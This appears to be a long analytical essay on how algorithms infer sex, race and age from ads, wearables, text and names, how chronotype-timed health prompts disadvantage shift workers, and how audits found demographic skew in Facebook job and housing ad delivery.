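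The adverts a person sees can also reveal information about them, because the platform has already tailored the adverts to them. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) analysed over 435,000 advert views from 891 Australian Facebook users, who had donated the data through a browser extension to the Australian Ad Observatory, a citizen science project. The researchers gave descriptions of the adverts to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, without training it for the task. The model predicted attributes such as education and employment status better than guesses based on census figures, and about as well as human judges.

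Phone data can mislead because some of it describes people other than the phone's owner. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), one participant marked an AI model's inference about reproductive health as "somewhat inaccurate". The model had failed to identify him as a man aged 25 to 34. In another case, a calendar entry for an ultrasound concerned a participant's pregnant sister-in-law.

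In *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wristband recordings from 91,037 people in Britain and China, without using anyone's sex or age. The model learned to fill in missing stretches of a day and to recognise different days from the same person. The researchers then fitted a simple linear model to its output, using only British data, and tested the linear model on other people in four health studies.

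The AUC for predicting sex was between 0.969 and 0.996. A single day of movement data was enough to reach 0.995 in the British test group. The correlation between predicted and actual age ranged from 0.68 to 0.85. Two of the four studies used volunteers who were probably healthier than average, but the other two aimed for nationally representative samples, and both had an AUC of at least 0.976 for sex.

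When Wang and colleagues used only the average and spread of each person's acceleration, the AUC for predicting sex fell to between 0.54 and 0.64. An app that stores only a simple activity summary therefore holds far less information about a user's sex than one that stores the raw recording.

General-purpose AI models are much worse at interpreting wearable data than XGBoost, a standard technique based on decision trees. *OpenMHC* (2026) compares methods on such data. XGBoost's age predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with actual age, while the correlation for Gemini models was at most 0.16.

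### Text and names

Language models do better with text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles and eight attributes, including age, sex and income. The best model was about 85% accurate. However, the researchers had labelled the profiles by reading them, and could fill in only 1,184 of a possible 4,160 labels. The 85% therefore measures how often the model agreed with a human reader when the text contained a clue. Identifying the sex or age of any Reddit user is much harder.

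*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could infer a Twitter user's characteristics from a single post. It used 10,000 posts by 1,000 users who had described themselves in a survey. Two models mostly refused. The third, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got race right 79% of the time, but 79% of the users were white. It recognised 96% of white users and only 17% of Black users. For six of the nine characteristics, it did no better than always naming the most common category, though it did beat that baseline for sex.

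Models can also rely on stereotypes when predicting group membership. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) notes that older people tend to write more formally in ordinary text, so a model can score well by assuming that formal writers are older. It tested six leading models on texts that broke this pattern and whose writers' ages were known, and describes how the models got ages wrong. A system that adjusts its answers to apparent age would treat a writer whose age it misjudged as a member of the wrong group.

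Names are more informative than single posts. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested language models on voter files from Florida and North Carolina in which people had reported their own race. The models predicted race with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for BISG, an older method based on surname and address. The samples were balanced, so accuracy would differ in the actual electorate.

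Sex is the easiest characteristic to compare across the studies:

| Study | Signal | Measure | Result | With no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski and colleagues | Facebook Likes | AUC | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Bertrand and Kamenica | Survey of products used or owned | Share correct | Nearly 100% | 50% |
| Bertrand and Kamenica | Social attitudes, 2016 | Share correct | 69% | 50% |
| Cai and colleagues | Alipay use, most confident 11% of records | Share correct | 97.7% | 50.3% |
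| Wang and colleagues | Wrist movement | AUC | 0.97 to 0.996 | 0.50 |
| Pagan and colleagues | One Twitter post | Share correct | 69% | 54% |

Accuracy was already high in 2013 for people with long records, and it remains low in 2026 when little data is available. The range of usable signals and the effort required have changed more than accuracy has. Kosinski and colleagues had tens of thousands of labelled users, Cai and colleagues needed 200, and Chen and colleagues needed none to train their model.

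### Personality as a weak proxy

Personality is harder than race or sex to infer from behaviour. Psychologists usually measure five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards worry and low mood. In the Facebook data, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.30 or less for the others. The questionnaires are imperfect too. When people took the openness test twice, their two scores had a correlation of only 0.50.

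Group differences on these scales are modest. Women typically score about 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on neuroticism and somewhat higher on agreeableness, while sex differences on the other three traits are mostly smaller. Older adults tend to be more conscientious and agreeable and less neurotic than people in their twenties, usually by a few tenths of a standard deviation, though some estimates are larger. These age comparisons can mix the effects of ageing with differences between generations.

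If men's and women's neuroticism scores follow bell curves of equal spread, with averages 0.4 standard deviations apart, the curves overlap by 84% and the AUC is 0.61. With equal numbers of men and women, guessing someone's sex from their score would be right 58% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

It can still make a large difference at a cut-off. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that insurance adverts might emphasise security to neurotic users. Suppose an insurer does this for everyone who scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the male average:

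$$\text{men: } 1-\Phi(1.5) = 6.7\%, \qquad \text{women: } 1-\Phi(1.5-0.4) = 13.6\%.$$

Women would see the advert twice as often as men. If the insurer raised the cut-off to 2 standard deviations, the ratio would rise to 2.4. This matters for any system that singles out people with extreme scores, such as a health app that offers extra support only to its most anxious users.

A personality score inferred from behaviour may be a stronger proxy for group membership than a questionnaire score, because the behaviour itself can be related to group membership. Users who liked Hello Kitty, for example, tended to score high on openness and low on conscientiousness, but they were also more likely to be African American and were slightly younger than average. An openness estimate based on this Like would therefore contain some information about race and age.

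### From prediction to use

Several of these studies make prediction look easier than it would be in practice, because comparing two groups leaves out everyone who is harder to place. Kosinski and colleagues' figure for race excludes the 13% of users they counted as neither Black nor white, and their figures for sexual orientation exclude anyone interested in both sexes. Bertrand and Kamenica group all non-white respondents together, so their 87% doesn't show how well purchases distinguish Black from Asian shoppers.

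Volunteers can also differ from ordinary users. Cai and colleagues excluded people who would not share all their attributes or whose answers didn't match Alipay's records, and whose attributes may be harder to predict. Kosinski and colleagues' volunteers were about 26 on average, so the results may not apply to older Facebook users.

Even an accurate prediction in a realistic sample would show only that a system could infer group membership. Wang and colleagues' results mean that a wristband company could probably work out its customers' sex, but they don't show that any company's coaching depends on it. The chest X-rays that Ceccon and colleagues used also revealed sex, but there was hardly any gap between the sexes with the original labels.

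A model that predicts a trait poorly can still recommend groups at different rates. Pagan and colleagues also asked their three models to pick 10 posts out of 100 to recommend, giving them only the text. The share of posts by authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the recommended posts than among the rest, although the models showed little ability to state an author's age. The models favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by the oldest authors and 15% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. Topic and the other measured features of the posts explained only part of the group differences. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might use information about the author that it doesn't report.

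Evidence that a system uses proxies for protected characteristics has to come from the deployed system. Facebook once sorted North American users into groups with an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic culture, based on their activity, connections and stated preferences, and let advertisers target those groups. *What Personalisation Can Do For You!* (Phan and Wark, 2021) recounts how the company resisted criticism for years before dropping the categories in 2020. Journalists later found that its advertising tools still seemed to allow racial discrimination.

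## Surveys and field trials: health prompts, body clocks and work schedules

Researchers can infer a wearer's sex almost perfectly from a wristband recording, but they can't tell from that whether advice based on the recording works better for men or for women. To find out, they need to know who receives a prompt, who is free to act on it and who benefits. Sleep and exercise apps are useful to study because some of them time their messages by chronotype, and surveys show in some detail whose jobs make it hard to act on those messages.

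### Measuring a body clock

The traditional way to measure chronotype is a questionnaire that asks when people would get up, go to bed or do demanding work if they could plan the day freely. The other common method uses sleep times on days off. People who are short of sleep after a working week tend to lie in, which makes them look later than they are, so researchers often apply a correction:

$$\text{chronotype} = M_f - \tfrac{1}{2}(D_f - D_w)$$

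Here $M_f$ is the midpoint of sleep on free days, $D_f$ is the length of sleep on those days, and $D_w$ is the average length of sleep over the whole week. Someone who sleeps from 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. on free days has a midpoint of 5:30 a.m. If she averages 7.5 hours over the week, the correction subtracts half of the extra 1.5 hours and gives 4:45 a.m.

For *Tracking behavioural differences across chronotypes* (2025), Roy, Bhattacharya and Kaski gave 19 people in the Helsinki area a questionnaire and collected a year of records from their Oura rings. Evening types slept later on free days, as expected from their questionnaire answers. But the midpoint of sleep moved later in all three groups (morning, evening and neither) around the winter and summer holidays, so even free-day sleep partly reflects the calendar. The ring's sleep score was lowest for evening types, although it improved during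 the year. With so few participants, one or two could account for this difference between groups.

Chronotype varies more with age than with sex. It gets later through adolescence until around 20, then gradually gets earlier. Young men have later chronotypes on average than young women, but the difference shrinks or reverses in middle age. There is less evidence on ancestry. In small American laboratory studies, African American participants had slightly faster body clocks on average than European American participants, which would tend to make them earlier types, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. A chronotype score is therefore a reasonable clue to age but a poor one to sex or race.

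### Who works at night

Work schedules, which employers set, also differ between groups. Wong, Alterman and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Overnight Work (1 a.m. to 5 a.m.)*, analysed a 2015 survey of 19,386 employed American adults. Of these, 14.2% reported working at some time between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. in the previous 30 days.

| Group | Worked between 1 and 5 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Men | 17.8% |
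| Women | 10.3% |
| Black | 17.2% |
| White | 14.5% |
| Asian | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 11.6% |
| High school education | 16.7% |
| University degree | 11.6% |
| Protective service jobs, such as police and guards | 47.4% |
| Transport and material moving jobs | 28.8% |
| Business and financial jobs | 6.1% |
| Education and library jobs | 4.2% |

The gap between Black and white workers is under three percentage points, compared with 43 between protective services and education. Hispanic and Asian workers were less likely than white workers to work overnight. Overnight work also doesn't rise or fall steadily with schooling, since people who hadn't finished high school (13.1%) did less of it than those who had.

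An app that asked users whether they worked days or nights would miss most overnight workers. Wong and colleagues' figures imply that only about a fifth of them described their usual schedule as a regular night shift. Over a third were on rotating shifts, and another third said they worked regular days. The figures also imply that about half of overnight workers slept less than seven hours, compared with about 30% of other workers.

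Wong and colleagues note that their estimate is almost five times a 2004 figure of 3.1%, and conclude that overnight work has probably grown substantially. I doubt it has grown by nearly that much, because the 2004 figure counted only people who regularly worked nights, and that group made up about 3.8% of workers in the 2015 data. Later data don't settle the matter, because the survey questions changed. CDC warns in *Work Organization Characteristics (NHIS 2021) Charts* (2025) that the 2021 night-work figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2015.

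Income and education are more closely associated with work schedules in some datasets than in others. In *Who Works Non–Day Shifts?*, Cho, Chodosh and colleagues compared national samples of workers from the 1990s and the 2010s, adjusting for age, sex and marital status. Among people with no college education, the share on day shifts fell from 86% to 77%, while it hardly changed among graduates. In the poorest quarter of households, the share on night shifts rose from 2.2% to 6.7%, compared with under 4% in each of the other quarters in the 2010s.

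Results on race depend on how studies group people. In a separate study of 10,293 Americans born between 1957 and 1964, Black adults were more likely than white adults to work outside the day shift at every stage from age 25 to 54, while Hispanic adults were about as likely as white adults. The national samples had too few non-white workers to break the results down by group. In those samples, 85% of non-white workers and 84% of white workers had day shifts in the 2010s, but the combined figure for non-white workers could hide a gap for Black workers.

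Time-clock records avoid errors in self-reported hours. Ferguson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Distribution of Working Hour Characteristics by Race, Age, Gender, and Shift Schedule*, used such records for 23,044 full-time workers at one American manufacturer from 2003 to 2014. Over half of white workers' shifts were day shifts, compared with 40% to 48% for other racial groups. Women were more likely than men to work permanent nights (15% against 11%), the reverse of what the national survey would lead one to expect. Men were more likely to rotate between shifts. The company's records didn't show workers' chronotypes or whether they had asked for the shifts they got.

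Designers who rely on travel surveys to learn when people are busy may underestimate how many work unusual hours. In *Beyond 9-to-5*, Ma, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared such a survey with location data from Los Angeles County. In the survey, 7.3% of work activities started between midnight and 6 a.m., compared with 18.5% in the location data. Some of that difference could come from how the software identified workplaces. But people also arrived home in the morning about three times as often in the location data, which is consistent with the survey undercounting night work.

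### Equal prompts, unequal gains

Suppose an app sends an exercise prompt at 7 a.m. to everyone it classifies as a morning type. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and half of each group are morning types, so each group gets 500 prompts. The prompt raises activity by 20 percentage points among people who are free to act and has no effect on anyone else. At 7 a.m., 80% of A's morning types are free, but only 50% of B's are, because more of B's morning types are at work or travelling.

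$$\text{A: } 500 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 80 \qquad \text{B: } 500 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 50$$

A gains 80 active people and B gains 50. As with the earlier 10 p.m. prompt, the whole gap comes from a contextual constraint.

If the app learns about each user separately, it will eventually stop prompting the people who never respond, 100 in A and 250 in B. A then gets 400 prompts and B gets 250, but the gains stay at 80 and 50 because the people it dropped weren't benefiting. They lose out later if their schedules change. For example, someone in B who moves to an afternoon shift could use a morning prompt but will no longer get one.

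An app with little data on each person may pool users by neighbourhood. Suppose groups A and B live in different neighbourhoods, and the app sends prompts in proportion to how well they seem to work. Every 100 prompts lead to 16 more active people in A and 10 in B. The app therefore cuts B's prompts to 10/16 of the original number, or about 313, and B's gain falls to about 31 more active people.

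It should stop there, because each prompt sent in B still works as well as before. But a careless designer might measure the gain per user instead of per prompt. Then B's response appears to weaken every time the app cuts its prompts, and the app cuts them again:

| Round | Prompts to A | Gain in A | Prompts to B | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 80 | 500 | 50 |
| 2 | 500 | 80 | 313 | 31 |
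| 3 | 500 | 80 | 195 | 20 |
| 4 | 500 | 80 | 122 | 12 |

By the fourth round, group B gets less than a sixth of group A's benefit, even though its members are just as willing to exercise and respond just as well when they are free.

### When a schedule looks like a trait

The example assumes that the app classifies chronotype correctly, which is hard for people who work at night. A nurse who works from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. and sleeps from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. may move only part of the way back to ordinary hours on her days off, sleeping from 3 a.m. to 11 a.m. The midpoint of her sleep on those days is 7 a.m., which would make her an extreme evening type, even if she would happily get up at 6 a.m. for a daytime job. Researchers have a separate chronotype questionnaire for shift workers for this reason, but a phone that records only the times its owner stops and starts using it has no comparable way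 to account for shift work.

Suppose that 30% of all workers are really evening types, that the app classifies day workers correctly, and that it labels 90% of night workers as evening types whatever their chronotype. If a share $n$ of a group works nights, the share of the group that the app labels as evening types is

$$0.3(1-n) + 0.9n = 0.3 + 0.6n.$$

If $n$ is taken from Wong and colleagues' figures for overnight work, the app would label 40% of Black workers and 39% of white workers as evening types. It would do the same for 58% of protective service workers and 33% of people in education jobs. The actual error would be smaller, because many people in the survey worked only occasional nights. Even so, a mislabelled chronotype would probably be mostly a proxy for occupation, and only a very weak one for race.

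The label also leads to bad advice, since a 10 p.m. wind-down prompt would reach the nurse three hours into her shift. The app might treat her sleep pattern as a lasting trait, even though it will change with next month's rota.

A score for regular sleep has a similar weakness. One common index takes the probability $p$ that a person is in the same state, asleep or awake, at two moments 24 hours apart, and rescales it as $200p - 100$. Someone with identical sleep times every day scores 100, and someone who completely reverses them from one day to the next scores −100. A worker on rotating shifts can't score well however carefully she plans her sleep. Car insurers that score night driving can similarly mistake a driver's work schedule for her disposition.

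Night work and late sleep may be linked partly because evening types choose night jobs or stay in them longer. Genes help to separate this explanation from the effect of the schedule itself, since a work schedule can't change them. Oxford Sparks' *Having the genetics of a night owl protects night shift workers* (2023) describes a study of 53,211 workers in UK Biobank, a large health research database. Regular night workers reported 13 minutes less sleep than people who never worked nights. A stronger genetic leaning towards eveningness reduced that loss by up to 28%, or less than four minutes, though the article calls this a strong protective effect. Genetic scores also tend to predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people used to build them, so they wouldn't be a fair way to correct an app's labels.

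Another study from the same database, *Identifying Risk and Protective Factors for Shift Work Sleep Disorder* (2025), found no significant association between chronotype and the disorder (persistent insomnia or sleepiness caused by shift work) among 10,787 night workers. Black and Asian workers had lower odds of it than white workers, and men had lower odds than women. These comparisons don't show who would cope best if everyone had to work nights, because people who cope badly may already have left such jobs, possibly at different rates in different groups.

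The work schedule itself is more clearly associated with sleep. *TILES-2018 Sleep Benchmark Dataset* (Feng, Booth and colleagues, 2025) reports how 349 hospital employees rated their sleep on a scale from 0 to 21, where higher is worse. Night staff averaged 7.6 and day staff 6.1, both above the usual threshold of 5 for poor sleep. An app that offered help to everyone over the threshold would therefore reach many people in both groups, but it wouldn't distinguish those who needed different advice because of their shifts.

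A phone can identify shift workers more accurately if it uses location as well as sleep data. Ma and colleagues identified them by looking for evening work, work that ran past midnight and long periods of work during normal sleeping hours. An app could use the same signs to attribute late sleep to a work schedule instead of a trait, but it would then hold much more sensitive data about where its users go.

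### What an adaptive app learns, and from whom

Just-in-time adaptive interventions aim to send support when a person needs it and is receptive, meaning able and willing to take it in. A long spell of sitting might indicate need, while driving would indicate low receptivity. Shift workers may be least able to use support at the times they need it most.

*Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reviews a common way of making the choice, the multi-armed bandit. Named after a row of slot machines, a bandit repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options and updates its estimate of how well each one works. It must balance exploring uncertain options against exploiting the one that looks best. Designers judge it by its regret, the difference between the reward it would have earned by always choosing the best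 option and the reward it actually earned.

An algorithm can have low average regret even when one group of users gets no benefit. Suppose 90% of users work days and 10% work nights. A morning message raises activity by 20 points among day workers and not at all among night workers. An evening message raises it by 5 points among day workers and 20 among night workers. On average, the morning message gains 18 points and the evening message 6.5, so a bandit with no information about schedules will settle on the morning message. It then adds no further regret when compared with the best single message for everyone, but night workers get no benefit. If designers add work schedules to the algorithm's inputs, it can learn to send each group the better message.

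Standard bandits also assume that each option keeps working equally well over time. Švihrová and colleagues note that this assumption usually fails in behaviour-change programmes, and suggest giving more weight to recent observations. That would help someone who changed jobs last year, but would help less with the factory workers in Ferguson and colleagues' data, who changed shift 19 times a year on average. Many of them would be on another shift by the time the app had learned what worked on the previous one, so asking them for their rota would work better.

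An app's algorithm learns more from the people who keep using it. Eiselt, Kirkendall and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health*, a framework paper written partly by consultancy staff, report that the median commercial health app keeps less than 10% of its users for 90 days. They attribute about 15% of the variation in use to demographics. Women and conscientious people tend to use the apps more, and a major reason people give up is that they struggle to fit an app into their daily routine. If shift workers leave early for that reason, the algorithm will have learned mostly from people with ordinary hours.

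People are more likely to stay in a trial than to keep using a commercial app, partly because trials pay and train participants and recruit people who are already motivated. The average benefit measured in a trial may therefore overstate how much a commercial app helps someone with an awkward schedule.

### A phone-based mental health model, by sex

An app has to detect a need before it can respond to it, and it may do this more accurately for some groups than for others. In *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022) tested this with ten weeks of phone records from 34 men and 21 women, including call volume and the variety of each person's contacts. They trained five kinds of model to predict whether a person's mental health score was in the upper or lower half of the sample. The best model was right for 87% of the men and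 71% of the women.

They then repaired the data with a method that compares people with others of their own sex. In its full form, a woman who makes more calls than 80% of women gets the same value as a man who makes more calls than 80% of men, even if he makes far fewer calls. The method requires data on everyone's sex, so an app that didn't record sex couldn't use it.

| | Before repair | After repair |
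|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for men | 87.2% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy for women | 71.3% | 76.8% |
| Gap reported | 15.9 points | 1.7 points |

Park and colleagues emphasise that overall accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. But accuracy fell by almost nine points for men and rose by between five and six for women, so the gap narrowed more because predictions got worse for men than because they improved for women.

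I wouldn't put much weight on the original gap. An accuracy of 71% among 21 women means about 15 correct predictions, and three more would have nearly closed the gap. The study reports a very small p-value, but it comes from running the models 100 times on the same 55 people, which doesn't show how much the results would vary with different people. A rough 95% interval for the gap that accounts for sample size runs from 7 points in women's favour to 38 in men's. Another model, a neural network, was slightly more accurate for women.

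The study also found that the best model labelled women as having good mental health only 68% as often as men. The study treats this label as the favourable outcome, but in an app that offers support to people with poor mental health, anyone wrongly given the label would miss out. A group that gets the label more often could therefore receive less help.

### Building advice around the shift

Tailoring can also narrow gaps. In the 7 a.m. example, suppose the app asked people when they were free and moved the prompt to that time. If the prompt worked as well at other hours, all 500 morning types in each group could respond, and both groups would gain 100 active people. Group A would gain 20 more than before and group B 50 more. Treating people differently according to their schedules would close the gap without making anyone worse off.

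In *Personalized Physician-Assisted Sleep Advice for Shift Workers*, Shen, Choto Olivier and colleagues tried to automate such advice for 61 intensive-care staff at two Japanese hospitals. Participants wore Fitbits and reported their work and sleep for five weeks. During the last four weeks, physicians reviewed the data and chose from 23 messages, some designed for shift work, such as advice to nap for about 90 minutes before a night shift.

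In their data, sleep varied greatly with the shift. People slept for about 220 minutes on average on days when a midnight shift followed a day shift, and about 400 minutes in another cluster made up mostly of day shifts after a day off. Advice based on a stable trait would treat those two kinds of day alike.

The researchers then trained models to predict which messages the physicians would choose. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the cases where a physician chose the message and raises fewer false alarms. For people the model hadn't seen before, the best score for "darken the bedroom" was 0.70, compared with 0.16 for random guessing. For the nap before a night shift, it was only 0.09, compared with 0.03. General sleep advice was therefore much easier to automate than advice about the night shift, although the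 system was mainly meant to help shift workers.

Predicting a physician's choice is also different from improving someone's sleep, and the study had no comparison group without advice. Physicians included a message to continue current sleep habits nearly half of the times they gave advice, and participants said they would struggle with that only 0.5% of the time. They reported difficulty more often with advice to stop consuming caffeine three hours before bed, in 10 of 38 cases.

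Shen and colleagues describe a less encouraging earlier trial, which randomly assigned 83 shift workers with insomnia to group therapy, a self-help version or basic education about sleep. Sleep and insomnia improved with both forms of therapy, but not significantly more than with education. All three helped workers with signs of shift work sleep disorder, whose schedules seemed to be causing the trouble, less than those without.

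Tailoring by demographics may help too. In another project they describe, a system used demographic, exercise and sleep data to compare each participant with similar people among a million users of a wearable device. It then recommended whatever was most strongly associated with better sleep in that group. These recommendations lengthened sleep more than general advice did. A designer who removed age and sex to prevent unequal treatment might lose some of that benefit.

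There is little evidence on whether trait-based prompts create demographic gaps. None of these studies randomly assigned people to chronotype-timed or ordinary prompts and then compared the benefit by race, sex or income. There is good evidence that schedules differ between groups and that shift work disrupts sleep, but the claim that chronotype-based coaching widens gaps between protected groups is still mostly an inference from this.

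Small samples are a large part of the problem. In the 7 a.m. example, the prompt raises activity by 16 percentage points among A's morning types and 10 among B's. If a trial observed each person on one morning, and about 30% would be active without the prompt, it would need roughly 390 morning types, split equally between the groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of 13 points. It would need about 7,300 for the same chance of detecting the six-point difference between the groups. Observing each person repeatedly would reduce both numbers, but the ring study had 19 participants, the mental health study 55 and the intensive-care study 61.

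## Experiments on advertising platforms: who is shown jobs, housing and courses

Researchers who study adverts can get much larger samples than those who study health apps. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) spent $50 on each advert, and every advert in their main tests reached at least 1,500 people within a day. They bought the adverts as ordinary customers of the platform.

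After an advertiser sets the target audience, the platform chooses which eligible users see the advert. This step is called ad delivery. The experiments look for skew, a difference in make-up between the people who could have seen an advert and those who did.

### How an auction chooses the viewers

Whenever there is space for an advert on someone's screen, Facebook holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to rank them:

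$$\text{total value} = \text{advertiser bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the probability, as predicted by Meta's AI models, that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on a link. Advertisers usually set only a budget and a goal, and Meta bids for them. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the bid also depends on how likely the user is to meet that goal.

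Suppose an employer will pay $2 per click, and the system predicts that 1.5% of men and 1% of women will click. Ignoring the quality score, the advert is worth 3 cents when shown to a man and 2 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival advert is equally likely to be worth anything from 1.5 to 3.5 cents, the employer wins 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women. If equal numbers of men and women are online, three quarters of the viewers are men, although men were predicted to be only one and a half times as likely to click.

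This can happen even if the system has no record of anyone's sex. It can learn that people who like certain pages tend to click on certain job ads, and Kosinski and colleagues' study showed how well Likes can predict a person's sex.

Prices can also cause skew, even if the system makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose the advert is worth 3 cents for every user, but other advertisers compete harder for women, so the best rival advert for a woman is worth between 2 and 4 cents. The employer still wins 75% of the auctions for men but only 50% of those for women, so 60% of the viewers are men.

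### A science-careers advert and the price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a field test of an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. The advert was aimed equally at men and women, but more men saw it. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, point out that women were consistently more likely to click on it, so greater interest among men is an unlikely explanation. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed the skew to the advert losing more of the auctions for young women, who cost more to reach.

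Ali and colleagues tested this explanation by running identical adverts on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. Since only the budget changed, this is good evidence that price affects who sees an advert.

For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. When the agency aimed separate campaigns at men and women in early 2025, it paid more for each view by a woman than for each view by a man.

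### The paired-ad design

To separate the platform's predictions from prices, Ali and colleagues ran adverts side by side. The design has four steps:

1. Upload a list of people and make it the target audience for both adverts. In many of their tests of skew by sex, Ali and colleagues used lists of a million random phone numbers, each of which matched about 220,000 Facebook users.
2. Make two adverts that differ in one respect, such as the picture or the job, and give them the same budget and goal.
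3. Run them at the same time, so that they face the same users and the same rival advertisers.
4. Work out what share of each advert's viewers belongs to the group, and compare the two shares.

If the shares are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the numbers of viewers are $n_1$ and $n_2$, and $s$ is the share among all viewers combined, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}.$$

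If each advert has 1,500 viewers and the shares are 52% and 44%, $Z$ is 4.4. If there were no real difference, $Z$ would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. We can't conclude much from one share alone. If men make up 60% of the viewers of both adverts, there may just have been more men online.

Ali and colleagues first compared an advert for bodybuilding with one for cosmetics. More than 75% of the bodybuilding advert's viewers were men, and more than 90% of the cosmetics advert's viewers were women. When the researchers removed the words and used a blank picture, leaving only the link, men made up 48% of viewers for the bodybuilding advert and 40% for the cosmetics advert. Restoring the words made little difference, but restoring the picture brought back the full skew. In another run, they swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions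 of men and women had reversed, although how often either sex clicked did not change significantly.

They then made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When they targeted all US users, men made up 58% of the audience for the hidden "masculine" pictures and 44% for the "feminine" ones. Viewers' reactions to the pictures couldn't explain this difference, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically and predicting who would be interested.

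### Inferring race from a map

Facebook told advertisers the sex of their viewers but not their race, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. North Carolina publishes voter records that include each voter's race. For one audience, the researchers took only white voters from Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington, and only Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other regions. Facebook reported viewers' regions, so the researchers could count a viewer in Charlotte as Black and a viewer in Wilmington as white. They couldn't assign a race to the viewers in about 10% of deliveries, which were outside the chosen regions.

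The weakness of this test is that Charlotte and Wilmington differ in other ways, so researchers can repeat it with a "flipped" audience of Black voters from the first set of regions and white voters from the second. If the racial difference has the same direction both times, the regions alone can't explain it.

### Lumberjacks, cashiers and cheap houses

Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job for 24 hours, using five pictures for each and linking to real vacancies. At the extremes, Facebook delivered the lumber adverts to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, the supermarket cashier adverts to one that was 85% female, and the taxi adverts to one that was 75% Black. Higher prices for showing adverts to women could lower the share of women in every advert's audience, but they couldn't produce a mostly male audience for one job and a mostly female audience for another.

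The racial results for jobs are less secure than the results for sex. The researchers didn't repeat these adverts with the regions swapped, so all the white voters in the audience lived in one set of regions and all the Black voters in the other. If people near Wilmington were more interested in lumber jobs than people in Charlotte, that would have looked like a racial difference.

They did use flipped audiences for housing. White users made up an estimated 49% of the audience for cheap houses for sale and 27% for luxury rentals. A generic advert linking to Google's home page also had a roughly 72% Black audience. The luxury rentals therefore reached about the same racial mix as an advert unrelated to housing, while Facebook steered the adverts for cheap houses towards white users. The housing adverts showed little skew by sex.

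European tests found similar patterns. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, reported in 2020 that Facebook had shown a German advert for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women, an audience that was 93% male. Price alone is unlikely to explain a figure that high, because Ali and colleagues' budget test changed the share of men by only about ten points. Global Witness, a British human rights organisation, paid to run real vacancies from the jobs site Indeed on Facebook, with gender-neutral pictures and wording. The Dutch lawyer Berty Bannor says in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that this test also found that adverts were delivered selectively by sex, and that the Netherlands' human rights institute has since ruled against Meta.

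### Two delivery jobs with the same requirements

US employment law can excuse a skew in who is shown a job ad if the skew reflects real differences in qualifications. A platform might argue, for example, that more men are qualified to work as lumberjacks. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, therefore paired vacancies that had similar requirements but were at companies or in industries with different shares of women, so that anyone qualified for one job should be about equally qualified for the other.

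They ran each pair on three audiences, first asking the platform to find people likely to apply. They then repeated the Facebook tests, this time asking the platform to show the advert to as many people as possible. The last three columns of the table give the number of trials with a statistically significant difference in the share of women.

| Job | Pair, with share of women in such jobs | Facebook, applications | Facebook, views | LinkedIn, applications |
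|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%), Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (14% to 19%), Netflix (35%) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Car dealers (18%), jewellers (62%) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

When Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to seek applications, it always delivered the advert from the employer with the higher share of women in its workforce to a higher proportion of women. The gaps were smaller when they asked only for views, so the advertiser's goal seems to explain part of the skew. They argue that Facebook is responsible for the rest, because an advertiser who wants as many viewers as possible hasn't asked it to favour anyone.

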